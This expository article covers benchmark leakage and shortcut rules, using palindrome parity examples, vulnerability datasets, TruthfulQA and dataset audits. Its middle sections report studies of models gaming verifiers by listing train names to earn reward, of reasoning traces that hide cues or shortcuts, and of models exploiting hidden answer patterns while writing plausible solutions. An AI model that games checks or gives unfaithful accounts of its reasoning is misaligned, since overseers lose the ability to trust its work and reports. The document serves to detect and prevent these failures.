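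Newer datasets replace invented decoys with molecules that laboratories found to be inactive, but this doesn't prevent every leak. LIT-PCBA, released in 2020, uses laboratory results for 15 proteins. In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025), Huang, Knight and Naprienko found 2,491 inactive molecules that appeared in both its training and validation sets, along with many close relatives among the active ones. A simple program that memorized molecules, with nothing to train, matched or beat the published results of advanced models. The fault lies in how the designers split the data, and a fresh sample without the overlap would expose it.

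### Code that looks vulnerable

Datasets for finding security flaws in software have had similar problems. Designers often collect vulnerable functions (small units of a program) from the records of security fixes, and take safe functions from elsewhere in the same projects or from the repaired code. The two groups can then differ in length, vocabulary and coding style. Some of these differences are partial evidence of a flaw, since certain operations really are risky, but others, such as the variable names common in a project, are unrelated to safety.

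In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested existing detectors on new examples they had collected from two real software projects, Chromium and Debian, and found that performance fell by more than half. They traced part of the problem to duplicated code and to features unrelated to the vulnerabilities, such as particular names.

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported an even larger drop. It introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with more accurate labels, no duplicates and test code newer than the training code. A seven-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 68.26% on an older dataset, BigVul, and 3.09% on PrimeVul. F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct. PrimeVul differs from BigVul in several ways, so the drop does not measure the effect of sampling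 rules alone.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined functions from the most popular vulnerability-detection datasets and found that one could almost never tell whether a function was vulnerable without seeing the code that called it. For example, a function that copies text into a fixed amount of space may be safe if every caller checks the length first. Yet detectors that saw only the function had been getting high scores, and the paper showed that word counts alone were enough to get them.

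The input in the palindrome and prime tasks contains everything needed to apply the target rule, but the input for most of these functions lacks some of the necessary context. A high score on them therefore has to come partly from something else, and a better model given the same input would still lack that context.

Some evaluations now give systems a whole program and ask them to demonstrate the flaw. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched large open-source projects for planted vulnerabilities. They had to supply inputs that triggered the flaws, which a system could not do from word counts alone. They found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 real ones that the organizers had not planted.

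## Tests that separate the two rules

A program that scores 100% on a generator's examples may follow the target rule or a sampling rule, and only an input for which the two rules give different answers can show which. When the sampling rule fits every label, as parity does on the palindrome task, the generator cannot produce such an input. An off-support test uses these inputs, for which the target rule still gives a definite answer. Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-ERM*, an early version of the study of program-writing models, that the returned code can be tested this way, for example on strings of other lengths.

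The search for inputs that separate the two rules works best when it starts from specific alternative rules. A tester lists other rules that would give the same labels, finds inputs on which each one disagrees with the target, runs the program on those inputs, and then examines how the program gets its answers. The generator's code is a good source of alternatives, because any property that a one-bit edit always changes is a candidate. Other candidates are properties shared by every positive example and the programs that the selection step discarded. A tester can also have a second model fit the labels by a different method.

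### Palindromes with two flips

Another rival to the palindrome rule, besides parity, is to accept a string if it is divisible by 3 when read as a binary number. Each 1 in the string adds a power of 2, and the powers 1, 2, 4, 8, … leave remainders 1, 2, 1, 2, … when divided by 3. In a string of even length, each mirrored pair has one place with remainder 1 and one with remainder 2, so a pair of ones adds a multiple of 3, and every palindrome is divisible by 3. The single flip that makes a negative adds or subtracts one power of 2, so the result is never divisible by 3.

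An even-length palindrome has as many ones in odd-numbered places as in even-numbered places, so the difference between the two counts, *d*, is 0. Flipping one bit makes *d* equal to 1 or −1. A program can therefore label every string correctly by checking whether *d* is 0, or only whether it is divisible by 2, 3 or any larger whole number. Of the two rival rules, parity tests divisibility by 2 and the binary-number rule tests divisibility by 3. For 100-bit strings, there are 50 different rules of this kind.

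Short strings are enough to show where the rules part.

| String | Origin | Palindrome? | Even number of ones? | Divisible by 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `110011` | palindrome | yes | yes | yes (51) |
| `010011` | first bit flipped | no | no | no (19) |
| `000011` | first and second bits flipped | no | yes | yes (3) |
| `101011` | second and third bits flipped | no | yes | no (43) |
| `001011` | first three bits flipped | no | no | no (11) |
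| `01110` | five-bit palindrome | yes | no | no (14) |

One negative example made by flipping two different bits in the first half of a palindrome refutes the parity rule. Both flips are in the first half because flipping a bit and its mirror image would produce another palindrome.

A two-flip negative separates the other 49 rules from the intended rule only half the time. Each flip raises or lowers *d* by 1 with equal probability, and these rules wrongly accept the string only when the two changes cancel. Three flips never separate parity from the intended rule, because they make the number of ones odd and both rules reject the string.

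Odd-length strings also test the whole family of rules, because the rules wrongly reject many odd-length palindromes. The middle bit of an odd-length string is its own mirror image, so a palindrome with a 1 in the middle has an odd number of ones. Parity rejects half of all odd-length palindromes, and the divisibility rule rejects about two thirds. Singhal and colleagues also tested 25-bit palindromes, where a program from their method scored 96%. Parity cannot explain that result, because it would score about 50% at that length. However, the program they selected at 100 bits may not be the one that scored 96%.

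### How many test strings

Suppose each test string has a chance *q* of exposing a rule, and the tester draws the strings independently. The rule then survives *N* of them with probability

(1 − q)^N.

To push this below a chosen risk α, the tester needs at least ln α / ln(1 − q) strings.

Half of all random 100-bit strings have an even number of ones and almost none are palindromes, so *q* is one half for parity. Parity therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance, or about 0.1%, of surviving ten random strings. The rule that *d* is 0 is much harder to detect because only 8% of random strings satisfy it. It has a 44% chance of surviving ten strings, and the tester would need 84 to reduce that chance to 0.1%.

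The table gives *q* for several kinds of test string. The last column is for the crude rule, which compares only the ten outermost pairs of bits. All strings have 100 bits except those in the bottom row, and the flipped bits are chosen at random from the first half.

| Test string | Even number of ones | Divisible by 3 | *d* is 0 | Ten outermost pairs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flip | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
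| Two flips | 100% | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| Three flips | 0% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Random string | 50% | 33% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 101-bit palindrome | 50% | 67% | 94% | 0% |

Each of these four rules has at most a 0.1% chance of passing ten two-flip strings. A program that compares every mirrored pair except one would still pass, because two flips always break at least one pair it checks. Random strings almost never expose it either. The generator's own one-flip negatives expose it only when the flip falls on the unchecked pair, which has a 1 in 50 chance of happening in each draw, so catching the program with 95% probability takes 149 of these negatives. New tests should therefore supplement the old ones.

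The same arithmetic also bounds errors from rules nobody has listed. If a program labels 300 random two-flip strings correctly, we can be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than about 1% of such strings, but this result doesn't bound its errors on strings of odd length.

Some benchmark designers have started using more test inputs per rule for this reason. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 generated puzzles in which a solver sees three coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule, and applies it to new grids. Each puzzle has ten test grids, compared with three in the older ConceptARC benchmark. The larger number is meant to give better evidence that a model has found the rule rather than relying on incidental colours or arrangements. An incidental rule that works on half of all grids would pass all three tests 12.5% of the time and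 all ten 0.1% of the time. One that works on 90% of grids would still pass all ten 35% of the time.

### Failures with other causes

A wrong answer off the support does not by itself show that a program uses a sampling rule. This Python expression compares the first 50 bits of a string with the last 50 in reverse order:

`all(x[i]==x[-1-i] for i in range(50))`

The program matches the target rule exactly on 100-bit strings, but it has that length built in. It stops with an error on a 20-bit palindrome because its loop runs past the end of the string, and it ignores the ten innermost pairs of a 120-bit string.

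Models that produce answers directly can also identify a rule but misapply it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave ConceptARC puzzles to three models and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. When given the puzzles as images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. OpenAI's o3 stated the rule 40.0% of the time and produced the right grid 29.2% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 23.5% and 5.8% of the time, so grading only the grids would have underestimated both models.

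The same caution applies to the results of Mondorf and colleagues. Their best model got 63.5% of individual grids right but solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of puzzles. A model that applied the correct rule perfectly would solve all ten, so each partial success involves either a wrong rule or a mistake in applying the right one, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

A control set can help show whether a program is following parity or has some other fault. Three-flip strings can't refute parity, because parity labels them correctly, but they are just as unfamiliar to the program as two-flip strings. A program that accepts every two-flip string and rejects every three-flip string is behaving as parity predicts, while one that does badly on both has some other fault. At odd lengths, palindromes with a 0 in the middle can serve as the control for palindromes with a 1 there.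 Parity accepts those with a 0 and rejects those with a 1, while a program that can't handle odd lengths should have trouble with both.

### Renaming the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only a model's final answer. The paper is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model by rewarding it whenever an automatic checker, called a verifier, accepts its answer.

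The tasks come from the benchmark SLR-Bench. A model is given facts about trains, such as the colours of their cars, and told which trains go east and which go west. It must write the shortest logical rule that explains the directions, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. Correct rules can be worded differently, so the usual verifier runs the submitted rule on the same trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. An answer that only lists the eastbound trains by name passes this check.

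Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT) runs each answer twice, first on the original trains and then on a copy of the task that has the same structure but new names. In the copy, `train0` becomes `t1` and `car0` becomes `c1`, while red cars stay red. A rule about red cars passes both runs, but a list of names fails the second because those names no longer occur. Helff and colleagues call an answer that passes only the first run a reward shortcut.

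They gave each model 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty and took one answer per task. These are some of the results:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tier: solved | Hardest tier: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 74% |
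| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 2% | 0% |

On the hardest tier, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% under the usual verifier and GPT-5 about 50%, putting the weaker model well ahead. Shortcuts were more common on harder tasks and when GPT-5 mini had more computing time for reasoning.

None of the models trained without RLVR took a shortcut, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to reasoning models trained with RLVR. They treat this comparison as evidence of an association, and even that is uncertain because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which was trained with it for longer, took 13.

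To test whether RLVR could cause the behaviour, the researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the usual verifier, the rewards for the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250 and then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This shows that a lax verifier can teach a model to list labels, at least for one small model on one kind of task. According to the project's demonstration page, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, SLR-Bench includes both verifiers, so other developers can train against the stricter one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes a complementary step, attacking the verifier with bad answers before training begins.

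Some answers were lists written as rules. On one task, GPT-5 listed a series of named cars, joined by "or", and wrote that a train goes east if it has any of them. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt demanded a rule, and joining the items with "or" is the obvious way to write a list as one. IPT can't distinguish between these explanations because it only tests what an answer does.

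Renaming catches only rules that depend on names. If every eastbound train in a task happens to have a short car, a rule about short cars passes before and after renaming, even if the designers intended a different rule. A similar test on palindromes would miss a rule based on whether the number of ones is even. Reversing a string or swapping its zeros and ones doesn't change whether it is a palindrome, but in strings of even length, it doesn't change whether the number of ones is even either.

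Changes that should alter the label are more useful. Shuffling the bits of a random 100-bit palindrome almost always destroys the symmetry but leaves the number of ones unchanged. The parity rule therefore accepts every shuffled string, so one shuffled string is nearly always enough to refute it.

### Reading and proving the code

If a model has written a program, the tester can read it as well as run it on samples. Anyone who reads the parity program `~sum(x)%2` can see that it never compares one end of the string with the other, and that shuffling the bits won't change the answer. Reading is most useful when *q* is tiny. The Fermat test for primes would pass almost any number of random tests, but a mathematician who recognizes `pow(2,n-1,n)==1` knows that it accepts some composites.

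A stricter check is to prove that the program is equivalent to a reference program that everybody accepts as a statement of the target rule. For short inputs, the tester can run both programs on every possible string. There are about 2.1 million bit strings of up to 20 bits, and a computer can test them all within a minute or so. This would expose parity immediately, because the one-bit string `1` is a palindrome with an odd number of ones.

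A test on 20-bit strings would not expose a program that compares only the ten outermost pairs, since those strings have only ten pairs. Si and Zhang mention the same danger in their work on learning from examples, where they compare programs by running them on a finite set of inputs. If the set is too small, two programs can agree on every input in it and still differ on others.

There are too many 100-bit strings to test one by one, but a logic solver can cover them all. The tester writes "the program and the reference give different answers" as a formula with 100 unknown bits, and the solver searches for values that make it true. Any solution is a counterexample, which for parity might be a two-flip string. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the program and the reference agree on every string of that length. Unlike a list of separating tests, this proof excludes all rivals,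 including those that nobody thought of.

To show that a program implements the target rule at every length, the tester needs a mathematical argument, which is short for palindromes. The expression `x==x[::-1]` compares the bit in each place *i* with the bit in place *n* + 1 − *i*. These are the comparisons that define a palindrome. The expression makes each of them twice and, when *n* is odd, also compares the middle bit with itself, which doesn't affect the result. The program therefore implements the target rule at every length.

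No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Some programs also aren't strictly equivalent to the rule they implement. For example, a Miller–Rabin program that tries a few random bases doesn't exactly match a definition of primality, but one can prove a limit on how often it errs.

None of this is possible with a model that outputs only labels. Singhal and colleagues also showed models 200 examples and had them label palindrome strings directly. With tools, GPT-5-Thinking scored 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%, but neither left a program that anyone could check. A model that answers one string at a time might use different methods for different strings. In principle, its weights define a function, but nobody can yet prove that a function defined by billions of weights tests for palindromes.

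### What a stated explanation is worth

Another test is to read the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that many models write before they answer. Experimenters have measured how often these traces mention a shortcut the model used. The standard method is to add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer D. When the model switches to D, the experimenters check whether its trace mentions the remark.

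*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. The paper tested seven kinds of cue, including misleading worked examples, which are the closest to a sampling rule. Rates also vary a lot between reasoning models. In a similar test on difficult science questions, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the cue in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%.

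These figures probably overstate how often a model would disclose a sampling rule. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles, some with hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. On the benchmark it comes from, a sampling rule is a helpful hint, because it always leads to the right label. The model may not have used some of the hints it left out, though, since it can reach a right answer without them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint, and that searching for mentions can also mislead when a trace refers to a cue that had no influence.

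Traces can also hide shortcuts that no experimenter planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined correct answers to 215 hard mathematics problems and found that some rested on illogical steps the model did not acknowledge. When the models tried those problems again, the fault recurred 65% of the time, against a base rate of 18.8%, so it depended partly on the problem. When asked to grade their own work, the strongest models called the same steps clearly illogical. Having a model review its own trace may therefore reveal shortcuts it did not acknowledge while solving the problem.

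Whether a model's reasoning trace reveals a shortcut seems to depend on how much work the shortcut takes. According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reveal exploits that need several steps of exploration but frequently carry out simple ones without mentioning them. If so, a model that tabulated remainders to find a rule about primes would probably leave a record, whereas one that noticed an even number of ones might not. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports a similar result. Models trained on artificial arithmetic problems skipped more of the written steps when a problem contained a feature that allowed a shortcut.

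Training can make traces more informative. Jia and colleagues describe a model that repairs faulty code by returning a table of the answers to the visible tests, while its trace presents an ordinary search for the bug. They change how the model learns from each attempt, strengthening the route from the prompt through the trace to the answer and weakening the direct route from prompt to answer. After this training, models' traces described their shortcuts more clearly.

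An explanation is most useful when testers can derive predictions from it. In the study by Beger and colleagues, the finished grid matched the model's stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. With the puzzles in text form, o3 scored 75.6%, while human participants, who saw them as images, scored 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people, though the data on people's rules were less complete. For one puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. Those numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the colours would test whether the model depends on them. Similarly, a trace that mentions an even number of ones gives the tester a reason to try two flips, but they are worth trying even if the trace describes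 mirror symmetry.

### Evidence from inside the model

Where there is no program to read, interpretability research can sometimes show how a network gets its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59. They traced which internal features influenced the answer and found that some calculated the sum, while others acted like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but did not mention the lookup table.

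The example also shows that the evidence can be hard to interpret, because both mechanisms contributed and there was no single rule to find. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' internal representations of grid puzzles cluster by operation, such as moving or recolouring an object. This suggests the models represent something general about the puzzles, but it doesn't establish which rule a model applies to a particular puzzle.

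A simpler internal signal is how early the model settles on its answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, trained small models on mathematics questions whose index numbers were secretly the correct answers. The models learned to use this shortcut while still writing plausible solutions. The researchers stopped each solution after every step and measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible answers. Models using the shortcut tended to become confident early, whereas confidence rose gradually in models working the problem out.

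For one model, this method detected shortcuts with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o reading the traces. On code questions with a similar hidden pattern, the method scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.38. When the cue was an open hint in the prompt, the method did only slightly better on code questions, scoring 0.633 to GPT-4o's 0.627.

Early confidence can have other causes, such as an easy question, and measuring it requires access to the model's probabilities. It also does not replace off-support tests. To decide which solutions were shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues removed the hidden pattern and checked whether the model's answer became wrong.

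## Finding and removing the leak in a dataset

Dataset designers can look for sampling rules before anyone tests a model on their data. The usual method is a partial-input baseline. They hide something the task requires, train a classifier on the rest, and check whether it does better than guessing on held-out examples. If it does, some labels can be predicted without the hidden part.

### Hiding the premise, then the question

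The method became well known through natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not determine the label, since "Nobody is outside" contradicts some premises and follows from others. But for the largest datasets, crowd workers had read each premise and written one hypothesis per label, and they often produced a contradiction by adding a negative word. Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of examples correctly in the SNLI dataset and 53% in MultiNLI, compared with about a third for guessing. They then used such a classifier to sort the test examples into easy and hard ones.

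Designers can audit a multiple-choice test in a similar way, by hiding the question and showing only the answers. TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, contains 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) describes two tricks for guessing the correct option in its multiple-choice version from the answers alone. The first is to rule out options that mean the same thing, since only one answer can be correct. If two options say that a song is about "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", both must be wrong. The second is to pick the odd one out, such as the only answer that predicts no harm.

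On the 256 questions TurnTrout analysed, always picking the odd one out scores 73%, compared with 22% for random guessing. The two tricks together would in theory score 79.6%, though a small error in the analysis may have inflated this figure. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 67% when it applied them without the questions. Another benchmark, HaluEval, tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers. On its question-answering part, a rule that rejects every answer longer than 27 characters is right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%.

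*New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* responds with a two-option version of the benchmark. Each question pairs the right answer with a wrong one chosen by hand and, where possible, similar to it in format and length. The paper also reports that the team's tests in 2021 and 2022 found little sign of models exploiting this kind of leak. Finding a leak shows that a model could exploit it, but a separate test is needed to show whether a given model does.

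The new version still leaks. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, including its length, how much it hedges, and whether it opens with a negation. Without the questions, it tells true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, so a rule that labels an answer true only if it opens with a negation would score about 60%.

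### Training on the test set

Many benchmarks now pair each question with an image or a video, and designers often run a "blind" test in which a model answers without it. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test only measures what the model learned beforehand. A model could score much higher after learning how the benchmark's answers are distributed. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half the counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench, a similar test with images, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them.

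Brown and colleagues therefore propose that designers audit a test set before release by training a model on it. They split the questions at random into five parts, train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four parts, without the images, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question is scored by a model that did not train on it. They then subtract the same model's score before training, to separate what it learned from the test set from what it already knew.

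On VSI-Bench the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, and on CV-Bench from 47.3 to 60.3. On MMMU, a collection of questions that need expert knowledge, it fell by 0.7 points. GPT-4o still answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so blind success on MMMU must come mostly from knowledge acquired in earlier training. The audit can also distinguish benchmarks that have similar scores on a blind test. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, whose designers had filtered out questions that models could answer blind. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by 5.4.

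A developer can benefit from such a leak without having the test set. Brown and colleagues wrote 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and trained a video model on them. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

They also offer a faster audit, which trains many small decision trees on hand-chosen features and shows which clue is responsible for the leak. For questions about an object's size, the average size for that type of object accounts for almost all the signal, because objects such as dishwashers hardly vary in size. Designers can then drop the dishwasher questions or find dishwashers of more unusual sizes.

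### What these audits miss

A poor score from an audit does not show that the data are clean. As Brown and colleagues point out, the score is only a lower limit on what a stronger learner could find, and no partial-input baseline can detect a pattern that involves the hidden part of the input.

In the one-flip palindrome data, the parity of all 100 bits gives every label, but checks that use only part of the input can miss this entirely. Suppose a designer hides the second half of each string, as one would hide the premise. The first fifty bits of a palindrome are random, and they remain random after the generator flips one of them, so the best possible classifier scores exactly 50%. Hiding the first half gives the same result. Any single bit is also useless for predicting the label, and so is the parity of any 99 bits.

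Giving the whole string to a classifier that cannot learn parity does not help. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on 200 examples each, and all three scored just under 50% on 100-bit palindromes. An audit with a model like these would probably have missed the leak.

Four standard machine-learning methods did better, scoring between 69.7% and 87.1%, and these scores should have prompted a closer look. If the flip is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first half, a rule that checks *j* of the fifty mirrored pairs scores 50 + *j* percent. Scoring 87% would then require checking about 37 pairs, yet the 100 training strings include only about one broken example of each pair. A second leak, such as flips that occur more often at certain positions, is a more likely explanation, though only the generator's code could confirm it.

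An audit needs a search method at least as strong as those available to the models the benchmark will test. When GPT-5-Thinking wrote programs for the palindrome task, the selected program scored 50% if the model couldn't run code and 100% if it could. An auditor without tools would have missed both the palindrome rule and parity.

A designer could use a program-writing model to audit a dataset. Singhal and colleagues did not use their method this way, but it would need little change. The designer gives the model the generator's code, some labelled examples and a program for the target rule, then asks for a different program that fits the labels and one input on which the two programs disagree. The designer can easily check both by running the code. If the new program scores 100% on fresh examples but gives the wrong answer on that input, the dataset has a leak.

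The request also needs to limit the rival program to the length of the target. Without that limit, a rival always exists when the support is smaller than the intended domain, because the model could copy the palindrome test and add an exception for a single string that the generator never produces. Such rivals are harmless, since no sensible search would choose them. The limit would exclude most of them and still admit parity. If the auditor finds no rival, a better auditor still might.

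### Drawing the negatives

The most direct way to repair a known leak is to change how the generator draws negatives. The sampler of Butoi and colleagues is a good starting point because it works for many target rules. It proposes random strings and edited positives equally often. The number of edits follows a geometric distribution with parameter 1/2, so it is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.

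For palindromes of 100 bits, suppose that each edit flips a different bit in the first half. Parity rejects a negative exactly when the number of flips is odd, which happens with probability

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

It accepts every palindrome and rejects two thirds of the negatives, so in a balanced dataset it scores (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 83%. If odd and even numbers of flips are equally likely, it scores 75%. Its score drops to 50% only if the generator always makes an even number of flips.

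Parity is one of several rival rules, and a dataset design that lowers one rival's score can raise another's. The table shows how the four rules from the earlier tests are expected to score on balanced datasets with different kinds of negatives. As before, *d* is the difference between the number of ones in odd-numbered places and the number in even-numbered places.

| Negatives | Even number of ones | Divisible by 3 | *d* is 0 | Ten outermost pairs match |
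|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flip | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Two flips | 50% | 75% | 75% | 68% |
| One or two flips, equally often | 75% | 88% | 88% | 64% |
| Geometric number of flips | 83% | 90% | 92% | 67% |
| Random strings | 75% | 83% | 96% | 99.95% |
| Half geometric, half random | 79% | 87% | 94% | 83% |

Random strings are nearly useless for detecting the rule that compares only the outermost pairs, and single flips are useless for detecting the other three. With the mixture in the bottom row, all four rules score 94% or less, which a test of 10,000 strings will easily distinguish from 100%. Adding strings of odd length would make the data even more varied.

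The actual sampler of Butoi and colleagues also inserts and deletes symbols, and their benchmark includes palindromes of even length. Replacing a bit changes the parity of the ones, while inserting or deleting a bit makes the length odd. A program that checks only whether the length and the number of ones are both even therefore rejects every negative with a single edit. If the positives are mirrored random bits, the chance that *k* edits leave both numbers even is

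1/4 + (3/4)(−1/3)^k,

which averages 1/7 over the geometric distribution. The program also rejects three quarters of the random strings, so it should score about 90% overall. A program that checks only the length should score about 77%.

Butoi and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on this task, including the LSTM, which reads a string one symbol at a time. With its best training objective, the LSTM averaged 76%, and its ten runs differed very little. In a separate experiment that used longer strings to choose the model, the best LSTM reached 88%. Both figures are close to what the two partial rules would score. This doesn't prove that the networks used those rules, but testing them on strings of even length with an even number of ones would be a quick way to find out. Neither rule could reach 100%, because the number of edits the sampler makes varies.

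### How much correlation to leave

Parity carries real information about palindromes of even length, because a string with an odd number of ones can't be one. In a dataset of half palindromes and half random strings, where the negatives aren't selected by parity, a classifier that uses only parity scores 75%. Using only two-flip negatives reduces that score to 50%, which removes this real information from the dataset.

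To lower the score to 50%, the generator must never produce a string with an odd number of ones. The data then contain no evidence that such strings are not palindromes. A new sampling rule that accepts all palindromes and every string with an odd number of ones scores 100% on the dataset but is wrong about half of all 100-bit strings. Restricting the last digits in a primality dataset has the same side effect, since a program could call every even number prime without losing accuracy on it.

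Language data have the same problem. Many TruthfulQA questions ask about something false, so a truthful answer will often begin with "No". If designers remove every question where this clue works, they may also remove many of the misconceptions the benchmark was meant to test. They only need to ensure that no simple partial rule comes close to a perfect score, and to publish the scores of the known partial rules beside those of the models. Readers can then see, for example, that a model scoring 76% on a dataset does barely better than parity, which scores 75%.

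### Filtering out the easy examples

When designers cannot easily make new examples, they can delete existing ones. Adversarial filtering uses classifiers to choose which ones. AFLite, for example, repeatedly trains classifiers on parts of a dataset, tests them on the rest, and removes the examples they predict most reliably. The benchmarks SWAG and HellaSwag, which ask for the most plausible ending to a passage, were instead filtered by replacing wrong answers that a classifier rejected too easily.

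*Judging by the Cover* filters the two-option TruthfulQA by removing one question at a time and refitting the surface classifier after each removal, because each removal changes which of the remaining questions are predictable. It then puts back any question that can return without restoring the leak. The filter keeps 476 of the 790 questions, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 68.9% to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 language models stays much the same.

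The paper also compares classifiers trained on the full and the filtered data, using test questions where the false answer has the features typical of a true one. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 27% after training on the full data and 45% after training on the filtered data. A score below 50% suggests that the surface features still misled the model, whether it learned them from the filtered data or in its earlier training.

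Any deletion changes a benchmark, so a filter needs a comparison with random deletion. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions with hand-written filters. For the video model trained on similar questions, the score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with them fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. An automatic filter widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7.

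As a side effect, the filters also changed the mix of skills the benchmark tests. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues also found that their two audits flagged largely different questions for removal, so a dataset cleaned using one audit may still show leaks under the other.

Selection can create a correlation in clean data. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, studied systems in which one network picks an excerpt from a review and another judges from the excerpt whether the review is positive. The first network may learn to include a full stop only when the review is positive. Full stops then predict the label in the selected excerpts, even though they carry no information about the reviewer's opinion. Filtering a dataset carries a similar risk, because the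 choice of what to keep can depend on the labels.

Deleting examples cannot repair the one-flip palindrome data, because parity labels every example correctly and would still do so on any subset. Repairing the dataset requires adding strings that parity labels incorrectly.

### Letting the learner ask

Another approach is to let the learner choose some of the examples. A generated benchmark already has a program that computes the target rule, and that program can label any input, including those the generator never draws. A learner that suspects parity could ask about 1100 and find out that the answer is no.

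*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a benchmark built from 1,114 Python functions. The model starts with ten examples of a hidden function's inputs and outputs. It can request outputs for inputs of its choice, up to a total of 30 examples, and can submit a program for checking up to two times. Software searches for an input on which the program and the hidden function give different outputs. If it finds one, the model receives it and can revise its program.

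In the 2025 study, the first programs written by o3-mini, the best of the 18 models, fitted all ten examples in 67.6% of cases but also passed the software's search in only 38.9%. More than 40% of the programs that fitted the examples were therefore wrong on other inputs. In one case, a model had to find a function that checks whether the items in a list are all different. Its first program compared the items in pairs, which worked on the examples. The counterexample was a list containing items that Python cannot put in a set. The hidden function raised an error on this list, but the model's program did not. The model then rewrote its program to use a set.

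A counterexample helps even when nobody anticipated the sampling rule. But the search for one can fail, so a pass in CodeARC means only that the software found no difference.

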